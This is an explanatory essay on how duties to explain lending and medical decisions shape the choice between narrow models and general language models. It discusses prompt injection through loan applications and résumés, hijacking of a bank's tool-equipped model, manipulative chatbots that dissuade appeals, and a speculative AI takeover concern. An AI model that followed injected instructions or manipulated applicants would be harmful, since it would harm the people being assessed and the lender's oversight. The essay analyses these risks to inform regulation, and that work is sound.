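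Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into an online form ran as a database command. They fixed it by making the database treat everything in the form as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that language models will ever get such a fix, because they only predict the next token and have no firm boundary between data and instructions. The post recommends limiting what a successful attack could achieve, for example by giving a model that reads strangers' emails no more access than a stranger would have. The lender could likewise block its model's access to other customers' records, but that wouldn't protect the loan decision, because the model itself makes it.

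Some job seekers already hide text in their résumés to influence screening software. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found such text in about 1 percent of almost 200,000 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. In more than 90 percent of those cases, the hidden text only added content, such as extra skills, and gave no instructions. Such padding could also fool a keyword filter, so fewer than one résumé in a thousand contained an attack that only makes sense against a language model. Loan applicants may have more money at stake, but these figures don't show how many of them would try.

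### Wrong facts

Unlike the scorecard, a general model can misread a bank statement, though the scorecard can still use a wrong figure if someone enters one. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 188 cases based on questions that users had asked a working loan assistant, such as which deposits count as large. The bank statements were synthetic but matched the patterns in real ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 80.8 out of 100. When a question called for a list of transactions, it sometimes included ones that didn't belong but never left out one that did.

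Even when a model gets few facts wrong, a large share of the documents it writes can contain an error. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI systems write 1,440 memos about public companies from official filings, then checked 77,272 claims against those filings. Fewer than 2 percent of each system's claims contradicted the filings, but between 37 and 41 percent of each system's memos contained at least one such error. One system, Codex, often stated that a company had not disclosed a figure when it had. A lender's model that made this mistake might refuse an applicant for not supplying a document that was in her file.

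If each of $n$ facts has an independent chance $p$ of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is $1-(1-p)^n$. A refusal letter is much shorter than a memo. With five facts and a 1.5 percent chance of error for each,

$$1-(1-0.015)^5\approx 0.073$$

so a lender that refused 50,000 people a year would send more than 3,600 letters with an error. The true number might be lower, because errors tend to cluster. The same formula predicts errors in about 52 percent of the memos, and the actual share was 40 percent.

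The choice of vendor also matters, because some models guess more often than others when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 second on a test of factual knowledge that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. But in October the firm reported that this model guessed on 50 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, compared with 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. These questions test recall, whereas the lender's model would be given the file. A lender should still test for guessing directly, since a high overall rank can hide it.

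### Unstable decisions

The scorecard always gives the same file the same score. A bank that uses a language model may have to show a regulator that identical customers get identical decisions, the audit scenario in *LLM Output Drift* (2025). Its experiments repeated financial tasks 16 times under each condition. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave fully consistent output when the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero. GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5 percent of the time. The tasks included summaries and database queries, so different output does not necessarily mean a different loan decision.

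A lender that rents its model may not be able to turn off the randomness in its output. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models don't apply the temperature setting, which controls that randomness, and that DeepSeek's documentation describes the setting as having no effect on its reasoning model. The lender can keep a record of each decision, but if an applicant complains, rerunning her file may produce a different decision.

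How an application is presented can also change the decision. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested six open models on résumés that gave the same qualifications in different wording, layout and style. Even a model that was good at picking the stronger candidates could change its decision when only the presentation changed. The loan test in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) is more encouraging for larger models. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma responded mainly to the applicant's profile, while other models' decisions varied more.

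A general model also responds to information that the scorecard never receives. Toles and colleagues added transfers from different names to the bank statements and asked the models which deposits could be of foreign origin. Across the seven models, 15.7 percent of transfers from English names were flagged as possibly foreign, compared with 74.0 percent of those from non-English names. Four of the models flagged every transfer from an Arabic, Hindi or Chinese name written in its own script. The wording of the question encourages guessing, and a flag is not a refusal, but flags could lead to extra checks and delays for people with these names.

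Changing the model can change the lending policy without anyone deciding to change it. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, show how this happens in emergency medicine. They asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, separately, whether to send the patient to hospital. From the two answers they worked out how many times worse each model treated a missed emergency than an unnecessary visit. If that ratio is $r$ and the probability of an emergency is $p$, the model should refer the patient when

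$$p>\frac{1}{1+r}$$

If a default is four times as bad for a lender as turning away someone who would have repaid, the lender should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 20 percent. A new model that behaves as if a default were nine times as bad would refuse anyone above 10 percent. It would refuse an applicant with a 15 percent risk, while a model that used the lender's 20 percent threshold would approve her, even if both models estimated her risk correctly.

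These differences are large in practice. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48 percent of clear emergencies. The other model families that Yamin and colleagues tested in their main comparison recognised between 94 and 100 percent but raised more false alarms. All the models were good at ranking patients by urgency, so much of the gap probably came from how they weighed missed emergencies against false alarms. Instructions that gave an explicit ratio between the two errors moved the more capable models in the right direction. A lender could use the same technique, whereas with the scorecard it only has to set the cut-off at 620.

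The decision may also require judgement about what a word means. If a lender asks for applicants with "stable employment", someone must decide whether a nurse who works through an agency qualifies. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that a language model decides what such terms mean by its own criteria and presents the result as neutral. A scorecard's designers also decide what its factors mean, but they have to write the definitions down, so an applicant or a regulator can challenge them.

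A lender that rents a model depends on the vendor for the life of the product. Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour of ChatGPT Health exactly, because the version in the earlier study is no longer available. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had to change models because a vendor had withdrawn one. If this happened to a lender, it would have to validate its credit decisions again on the vendor's timetable. It can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

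The lender may take on these problems without getting better predictions. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) again found that LightGBM outperformed language models without special training, and that combining the two brought no meaningful gain. It recommends language models only as a fallback where data are scarce, and only with independent audits.

### Abilities that lending never needs

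Some general models have capabilities that would be dangerous if misused and that aren't needed to assess a mortgage. OpenAI's announcement of one such model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a large advance in finding unknown software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, and states that this calls for stronger safeguards.

The extra danger comes mostly from having the model inside the bank, since an applicant who fills in a form can't chat with it and a criminal can rent the same model directly. If the bank's copy can run programs or search customer records, an attacker who takes control of it through an application can use a capable model to do those things behind the bank's defences, whereas an attacker who took control of the scorecard could only change some scores.

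The lender can remove most of this danger by giving the model no tools or outside connections. It could also limit the model's output to a decision and reasons chosen from a fixed list. A hijacked model could still approve a bad loan but could do little else. However, the fixed list would also remove the free-text explanation, which was the reason for buying a general model.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

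Many lenders have an employee review the model's decisions. An explanation should help the employee catch mistakes, but it can also make a wrong decision more convincing.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people and 12 difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw answers from a fictional AI system called Theta, some right and some wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither:

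| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased it only for right ones. People often agreed with the wrong answers, partly because the study used questions that most people get wrong on their own. Some explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that Brazil has over two-thirds of South America's people, but gave figures that amount to about half. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, so at least some of them were reading closely.

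In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to the lender's. They gave 320 people short profiles and asked them to predict either a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70 percent of the time, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but none of the explanations made people more accurate. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve. Because the analysis was unplanned, it is weaker evidence than the main result.

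*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations improved decisions. In the study, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that was right three times out of four. Those who saw explanations accepted correct advice more often, but they did not get significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. Following advice more often improves average accuracy when the adviser is usually right, but it would lower accuracy with a worse adviser.

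The experiment also tested showing people the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. People followed the advice more when the two conclusions agreed, but Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more likely to be right in those cases. A loan officer could likewise trust a model's letter too much because it cited several reasons for refusal.

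The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered logic questions from the American law school admission test after seeing ChatGPT-5's answers, 60 percent of which were right. People who saw only the answers corrected 27.5 percent of the AI's errors. Those who also saw its explanations corrected 47.5 percent and agreed with more of its right answers. Their overall accuracy was 72.5 percent, higher than the AI's. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference in accuracy was large and statistically clear.

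Explanations brought no such gain on visual puzzles. In a study with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation then raised their confidence but left their accuracy about the same. A likely reason for the difference is that a reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, but finds it harder to check a description of a pattern.

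By that reasoning, a loan officer could use an explanation to catch some errors but not others. If the letter says that repayments would take 52 percent of the applicant's income, the officer can calculate that figure from the file. But nothing in the file shows whether the model refused the loan because of it.

Experience may not teach the officer when to distrust the model. Jones and colleagues had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they ended up trusting the adviser that was always right 67 percent of the time and the one that was always wrong 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the one that was always right 38 percent. Lenders get poor feedback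 on their decisions. A bad loan may take years to default, and if the lender wrongly refuses someone, it never finds out that she would have repaid.

These studies compare people who saw explanations with people who saw fewer or none. They don't compare general models with narrow ones. A template that lists the reasons for a scorecard's decision might also make the officer more compliant, but the officer could at least check those reasons against the scorecard's points.

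### Persuasion

The strongest evidence on how persuasive current models can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, including four world champions. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, while a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

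The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People could barely tell when a larger share of the claims was false.

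Explanations of decisions may be less persuasive than these conversations. The models had instructions to change people's minds, the topics were politics and charity, and a typical conversation lasted at least ten minutes. A one-page refusal letter is more like the restricted version. When Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o for extremely persuasive explanations, people relied on them no more than on neutral ones, perhaps because the language was so exaggerated.

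The results are more relevant to a chatbot that discusses a refusal with the applicant. The chatbot could answer each objection within a second, with more claims than she can check. If the lender told it to reduce complaints, it might talk people out of appeals they would have won. In the political experiments, the average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that would be too slow to help an applicant who had only a few weeks to appeal.

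### Renting a model and building one

The risks so far concern one lender's system. In a broader version of the argument, explainability requirements also lead developers to build more capable models, which would increase risk for everyone.

A lender that rents an existing model doesn't make that model more capable, and its fees probably add little to the vendor's revenue. Suppose the lender processes a million applications a year, each application uses 5,000 tokens, and the vendor charges $10 per million tokens. The lender would pay $50,000 a year, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. Banks, insurers and hospitals together would spend far more, and a vendor that expected their business might invest more in its next model.

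There appears to be no published estimate of how much spending on frontier models comes from regulated industries, or how much results from their duty to explain decisions. Developers' advertising is weak evidence. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as an advance in long programming projects, scientific discovery, mathematics, health and cybersecurity. Health is a regulated field, but most of these uses would attract investment even if no one had a duty to explain decisions.

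Lenders also want a model that stays the same for years, gives the same answer to the same input and produces accurate explanations of its decisions, and frontier developers mostly offer something different. Medium-sized models already achieve most of the measured gain in faithfulness, so lenders who took the law seriously might put more money into small, stable models. The broader claim can't be ruled out, but it has much less support than the claim that a particular deployment becomes riskier.

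### The systemic-risk threshold

The EU's AI Act also regulates the use of a model separately from its development. An AI system that scores people's credit is high-risk because of what it does, whatever its size. Other rules require all developers of general-purpose models to document their models and give information to companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source releases. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

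Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the stricter group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also add models below the threshold, for example because of their reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, so widespread use by lenders could help bring a model under the stricter rules.

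A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Qwen3-4B, the model that Cheng and colleagues adapted for mortgages, has about four billion parameters, and its developer, Alibaba, reports training on about 36 trillion tokens. That gives

$$6\times(4\times10^{9})\times(3.6\times10^{13})\approx 8.6\times10^{23}$$

or about a twelfth of the threshold. The lender's own training would barely change the total. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would take about $2.4\times10^{18}$ operations by the same estimate. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its legal developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

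A lender can therefore get written explanations from a model that the Act does not presume to pose a systemic risk. If the lender rents a model above the threshold, the developer must meet the extra duties, as it would even if no lender were a customer. The threshold is only a rough guide to danger because it doesn't count the computing a model uses to answer.

### Hidden shortcuts in narrow models

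Keeping a narrow model can also be risky, especially if it is opaque. In a 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained an image network to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34 percent of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent from the other. The network had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from those systems and 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

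The drop probably happened because the pneumonia detector could score well by recognising the hospital. A network could identify the hospital system from the image more than 99.9 percent of the time, partly from the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray. Ranking patients only by hospital system gave an AUC of 0.86 on the original two systems. A hospital that saw only the detector's accuracy figure and a probability for each patient would have had little reason to suspect this shortcut.

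A model that writes down its reasons gives people more to inspect. Toles and colleagues read the reasoning behind all 36 of Gemini's wrong answers on transaction lists and sorted most of them into four types, such as misreading what a payment was for or assuming that every wire transfer is international. Diagnosing these errors from the answers alone would have taken longer. A lender can respond to errors like these by clarifying its instructions or adding a rule.

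A doctor can catch some errors by comparing a model's report with the X-ray, such as when the report mentions fluid around the lungs and the X-ray shows none. But a model that relied on a hospital's markers might well mention fluid anyway, because reports on pneumonia usually do. General models take shortcuts too, since some can do well on medical image tests without receiving an image.

Zech and colleagues found the problem in their network by testing it on patients from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training images. The test required no written reasons from the network, and a clinic can run it on a narrow classifier or a general model.

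## How the wording of a rule affects the choice of model

The risks of a general model arise only if an organisation adopts one, and the wording of an explanation duty can affect whether it does. Suppose a legislator is choosing among four rules for automated decisions:

1. Give the main factors behind the decision.
2. State what would have changed it.
3. Justify it in prose.
4. Have the system explain itself.

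The lender starts with its scorecard and refuses 50,000 applicants a year. The clinic buys its lesion classifier from a manufacturer. If each wants to comply as cheaply as possible, these are the likely results:

| Rule | Lender | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Main factors | Scorecard and standard phrases | Concept bottleneck model |
| What would have changed it | Scorecard, rerun with altered figures | Concept bottleneck model, rerun with altered scores |
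| Justification in prose | Scorecard, with staff or a language model writing the letters | Existing classifier, with the doctor writing the reasons |
| System explains itself | Scorecard, or a small language model if the rule is strict | Concept bottleneck model, or a small vision-language model if the rule is strict |

### The lender's cheapest option

If a rule requires the lender to give the main factors in a decision, the lender can comply with almost no extra work, since the scorecard already produces them. The lender could also comply using a boosted-tree model with SHAP. It could use a language model only if the factors the model named were the ones that determined the decision, which the lender would have to test.

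A lender can produce a counterfactual with any model it can rerun. A language model's decisions can vary between runs, so the lender would have to run each altered file several times to be sure that the change caused the different decision.

The cost of justifying decisions in prose depends mostly on how many letters the lender has to write. Suppose a letter takes an employee 20 minutes at $40 an hour, or about $13. If 2 percent of refused applicants ask for one, the lender writes 1,000 letters a year for about $13,000. If every refused applicant must get one, it writes 50,000 for about $667,000. A language model might draft each letter about the scorecard's decision for 5 cents, with the scorecard still making the decisions, but testing and supervising the language model could cost, say, $100,000 a year. On these invented figures, the language model becomes cheaper at about 7,500 letters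 a year.

A rule that requires the system to explain itself is ambiguous. If "system" includes the program that prints the letter, the scorecard complies. If the model that decides must also write the reasons, the lender needs a language model, and the cheapest is probably a small open-weight one like the mortgage model of Cheng and colleagues. The lender would then have to validate the model's decisions, test its explanations and protect it from instructions hidden in applications.

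The lender could also easily get around a strict rule. It could give a small language model only the scorecard's points, instruct it to refuse anyone below 620, and have it write the letter. The language model would formally make and explain the decision, but the scorecard would still determine the result. To close this loophole, the legislator would have to require the language model to do the judging, and applicants would probably gain little from that.

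### The clinic's cheapest option

The clinic's existing classifier can't name factors that a patient would understand, so even the mildest rule requires a change. A concept bottleneck model would comply. At $150 an hour, the 111 hours of expert labelling estimated earlier would cost the manufacturer about $17,000, which it could spread over every clinic that buys the product.

Labels from a general model such as CLIP would be even cheaper. If nobody checks whether the border score measures borders, the cheapest product is a concept bottleneck model with unreliable concepts. The rule would then have led the manufacturer to use a general model to build the classifier, though not necessarily to run it.

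A rule that requires counterfactuals needs a similar check. The existing classifier could formally comply by listing pixel changes too faint to see, so the rule should require a change that a person can recognise, such as a more even colour.

Justifying a referral in prose may not require new software. A doctor who examines the lesion can give her own medical reasons and treat the classifier's output as one piece of evidence. If she refers 1,000 patients a year and spends two minutes on each explanation, the explanations take about 33 hours a year. The pressure to buy a model that can write explanations is much stronger for the maker of a phone app that no doctor supervises.

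If the rule requires the system to explain itself, a concept bottleneck model that prints its scores might be enough. Only a rule that required the model making the decision to write its explanation in free text would push the manufacturer to use a vision-language model, and researchers have already adapted lightweight ones to skin disease.

### What banks do in practice

Surveys suggest that banks have widely adopted language models but mostly use other models for lending. A 2026 survey reported by Fintech News found that 75 percent of financial firms used classical machine learning, commonly for tasks such as fraud scoring and credit underwriting, and 71 percent used generative AI. EBA (2025), the European Banking Authority's survey of banks, found that 55 percent used general-purpose AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) in processes involving consumers.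 The most common uses included fraud alerts and customer assistance.

For credit scoring, by contrast, ECB Banking Supervision, the arm of the European Central Bank that oversees large banks, found that the 13 banks in its workshops mainly used models based on decision trees. People made most of the credit decisions with the model's support, although the banks sometimes automated decisions on small retail loans. The banks did not all understand explainability in the same way. The sample was too small to represent the whole sector.

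Explanation duties probably contributed to this pattern. In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) linked the continued use of logistic regression and decision trees to regulators' demands for transparency. More recently, Central Banking's *Ex-OCC chief urges new approach to AI explainability* called explainability one of the biggest hurdles to banks' adoption of language models. If that is right, these duties have mostly held banks back from language models, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

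*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found in a global survey that 79 percent of regulators considered explainability important or critical to their objectives. Fifty-six percent of regulators, but only 37 percent of firms, considered opacity a leading technical risk. Half of the firms used explanation methods, and the others did not or were unsure. The others may include firms whose models are simple enough not to need such methods, so the figure doesn't show how many firms leave their decisions unexplained. The report also describes workshops where participants from supervisors and financial institutions noted little willingness to use generative AI for high-stakes purposes.

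None of these figures isolates the effect of a duty to explain decisions. Banks might avoid language models for lending because the older models predict better, or because supervisors haven't issued detailed guidance. Other rules also favour simple models. Advisense's *The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models* (2025), a consultancy's analysis, concludes that a classic scorecard with fixed weights probably falls outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system. A scorecard that updates itself is probably covered, which gives lenders a reason to keep the weights fixed.

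### The case for explanation duties as a brake

The blog post *Require AGI to be explainable*, dated 20 September 2023 and also published on the forum LessWrong, supports explanation duties, though the blogger has little sympathy for people refused loans and suspects that many of them want a scapegoat. The blogger favours a duty because it would burden systems that "think in inhuman concepts" more than systems people can hope to understand. Developers would then have a reason to avoid the systems that are hardest to align, meaning to make them pursue the goals people intend.

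Under this proposal, separate, relatively specialised AIs that people have vetted vary the conditions and record when a system's answer changes, rather than asking the system for its own reasons. Suppose a system has classified a photographed plant as a tree rather than a bush. The explaining AI should vary something meaningful, such as the plant's height, because changing one pixel at a time would produce a long and useless list. Varying the height requires an automated way to find out what the system has concluded about it, which a concept bottleneck model would provide if height were among its concepts.

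Whether an explanation requirement would slow the more capable and riskier systems depends on what it counts as an explanation. A large language model writes in human concepts regardless of what it computes internally, so it would easily satisfy a rule that accepted its own account. A boosted-tree model that can only score loans would fail the same rule. The language model would face the extra burden only if the rule required someone to test what changes its answers. For the lender, those tests amount to a counterfactual search, which works well on a scorecard.

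The blogger has technical and legal doubts about the proposal. A powerful AI's answer to whether it plans to take over the world may depend on its estimate of its chances, so rewording the question would reveal little. Researchers would have to alter that estimate inside the system. The blogger doesn't know whether this is feasible, fears that developers would falsely claim to have found the relevant belief, and worries that changing it could prompt the system to attempt a takeover. A law might also be so broad that it blocked valuable software or so full of loopholes that it did nothing, and people would argue endlessly over whether an explanation was adequate. The post ends with only a "lukewarm endorsement" of the proposal.

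### Two proposals for bank supervisors

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) considers how supervisors should treat models that banks can't fully explain. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the paper, but the views are the authors' own. They point out that existing guidance applies the most intensive controls to the riskiest models, and that opacity adds to a model's risk. Under this guidance, explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it.

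Under one proposal, a bank would have to justify choosing a complex model by testing it against simpler ones in varied conditions. If the complex model performed clearly and significantly better, the supervisor could allow it even if it fell somewhat short of the explainability standard. The bank would then need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight, and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme situations. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit the types of loan covered or how far the model can reduce the requirement.

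This exception would probably help the lender to use boosted trees rather than a language model. Language models have generally not beaten boosted trees at predicting defaults, so the lender would struggle to show the necessary improvement with one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also expect that large language models may be limited to low-risk work because banks don't know how developers trained them. Guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter. It says a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it. Read literally, this would exclude every rented large language model.

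Michael Hsu's *AI Actionability Over Interpretability* (2025) proposes a standard that would make language models easier for banks to adopt. Hsu was Acting Comptroller of the Currency, the head of the agency that supervises national banks in the United States, until February 2025. Under his standard, which he calls actionability, a bank would not have to understand how a language model works internally, provided that it could see enough to diagnose and fix a failure.

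In *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, Hsu proposes three ways to check how an AI system produced its output. Staff can read the model's written reasoning to look for a faulty step. They can break a task into a chain of fixed prompts and check the output of each. When several AI agents work together, software can record what each one did.

The example of a prompt chain is a money-laundering investigation with ten prompts. Among other things, the model has to summarise the transaction, mark each warning sign as true or false, write a narrative, and recommend whether to report the case. If the recommendation is wrong, staff can find and revise the prompt that caused the error. In one step, however, the model has to list its five main "drivers with weight percentages", and nothing guarantees that those percentages describe what the model did. Hsu acknowledges that written reasoning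 can be unfaithful and that prompt chains are vulnerable to prompt injection.

A lender could use the same technique for loans. One prompt would extract the applicant's income from her documents and another her debts, and ordinary code would calculate her debt-to-income ratio and apply the lending policy. This is a sensible design, but each such step leaves less for the language model to decide, and with enough of them the system becomes a scorecard that uses a language model only to read documents.

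Hsu's proposal covers how a bank controls its models internally, not what it tells customers in letters. Repairing a model helps later applicants, but someone who has just been refused still needs to know why. If supervisors adopted the proposal, lenders would face one fewer obstacle to using language models but would still have to give each refused applicant an accurate reason. The proposal would therefore work best alongside a test of whether those reasons are accurate.

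### Testing whether explanations are faithful

A rule could require test evidence that explanations are faithful. The tests would change both the facts a letter cites and facts it leaves out, such as the applicant's religion, and check how this affects the decision.

The lender can afford the computing if it tests a sample. At 5 cents a run, testing 20 altered versions of a file and running each version ten times costs $10. Testing all 50,000 refusals would cost $500,000 a year, and testing 1,000 would cost $10,000. But a sample of a few hundred files might miss a bias as small as the religious bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found.

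The lender initially pays for these tests and may pass the cost on to borrowers. It also has to find people who can run them. In the Cambridge survey, about half of the AI vendors rated their financial clients' expertise in explanation methods as low or non-existent. Supervisors could run some tests themselves, funded by the public or by fees on banks. The Bank for International Settlements is building prototype tools for this in Project Noor, with authorities in Hong Kong and Britain. Independent tests are also useful because a lender can't easily train its model to pass them.

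Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, show why the tester should look for a particular harm. In their theoretical model, a regulator can't read a lender's full scoring model and sees only a summary based on a few factors. The regulator can control what appears in the summary, but the lender chooses the rest. The resulting score is

$$\hat f(x)=x_S'\beta^P+r^A(x)$$

where $x_S$ contains the factors in the summary, $\beta^P$ contains the weights the regulator wants, and $r^A(x)$ is the part of the lender's preferred model that the summary doesn't capture. If the summary covers past defaults but not home-equity credit lines, the lender can treat those credit lines as it likes, even if they signal trouble in a recession. A duty to give the main factors has the same gap.

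Blattner and colleagues then tested the idea on credit records, using boosted trees with more than 500 factors. Without regulation, non-minority applicants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to get approval. A summary chosen to describe the model's average behaviour reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and one chosen to reveal group differences reduced it almost to zero. The medical equivalent would be to check how a classifier treats the kinds of patient that the clinic sees but that were mostly missing from the manufacturer's data.

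### Accepting counterfactuals

A rule stating that a counterfactual explanation is enough would remove most of the legal uncertainty that might tempt a lender to buy a more fluent model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may also suit ordinary consumers better than technical explanations.

The lender gives up little except some information about its cut-offs. The applicant bears the larger risk, because she might spend six months paying off debt and then find that the lender has changed its policy. The rule could shift that risk to the lender by requiring it to honour the statement for a fixed period, as long as nothing else in her file has changed.

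### Preferring the least capable adequate model

A rule could also require an organisation to use the least capable model that does the job well enough. It would have to pay to build and test alternatives, but might save money on running the model. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) found in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* that interpretable models with only ten factors performed about as well as an opaque one.

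A legislator might confuse limited capability with simplicity. In the experiment by Blattner and colleagues, restricting the lender to a simple regression made predictions considerably worse and narrowed the approval gap by only 1.0 percentage point. Such a rule would lead to more borrowers being wrongly refused. A more complex model could have been both fairer and more accurate while still being unable to do anything except score borrowers. The rule should therefore favor models that can do fewer unrelated tasks, whatever their internal complexity. It would also have to define "well enough", for example as a maximum increase in wrongful refusals or missed cancers compared with the best available model.

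### Separating the decider from the explainer

Finally, a rule could require one system to make the decision and another to explain it. Little seems to be lost this way, since outside explanations were almost as helpful as a model's own in experiments by Mayne and colleagues. The lender could keep its scorecard and write its explanations with a template, or with a language model whose letters are checked.

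The lender or the clinic's manufacturer would pay for the second system. The extra cost is trivial for a scorecard and a template. It is higher for an opaque image classifier, because a separate explainer still needs meaningful factors, and that cost would burden small manufacturers most. They could share the cost by buying a common tool, but a fault in that tool would then affect every product that relied on it.
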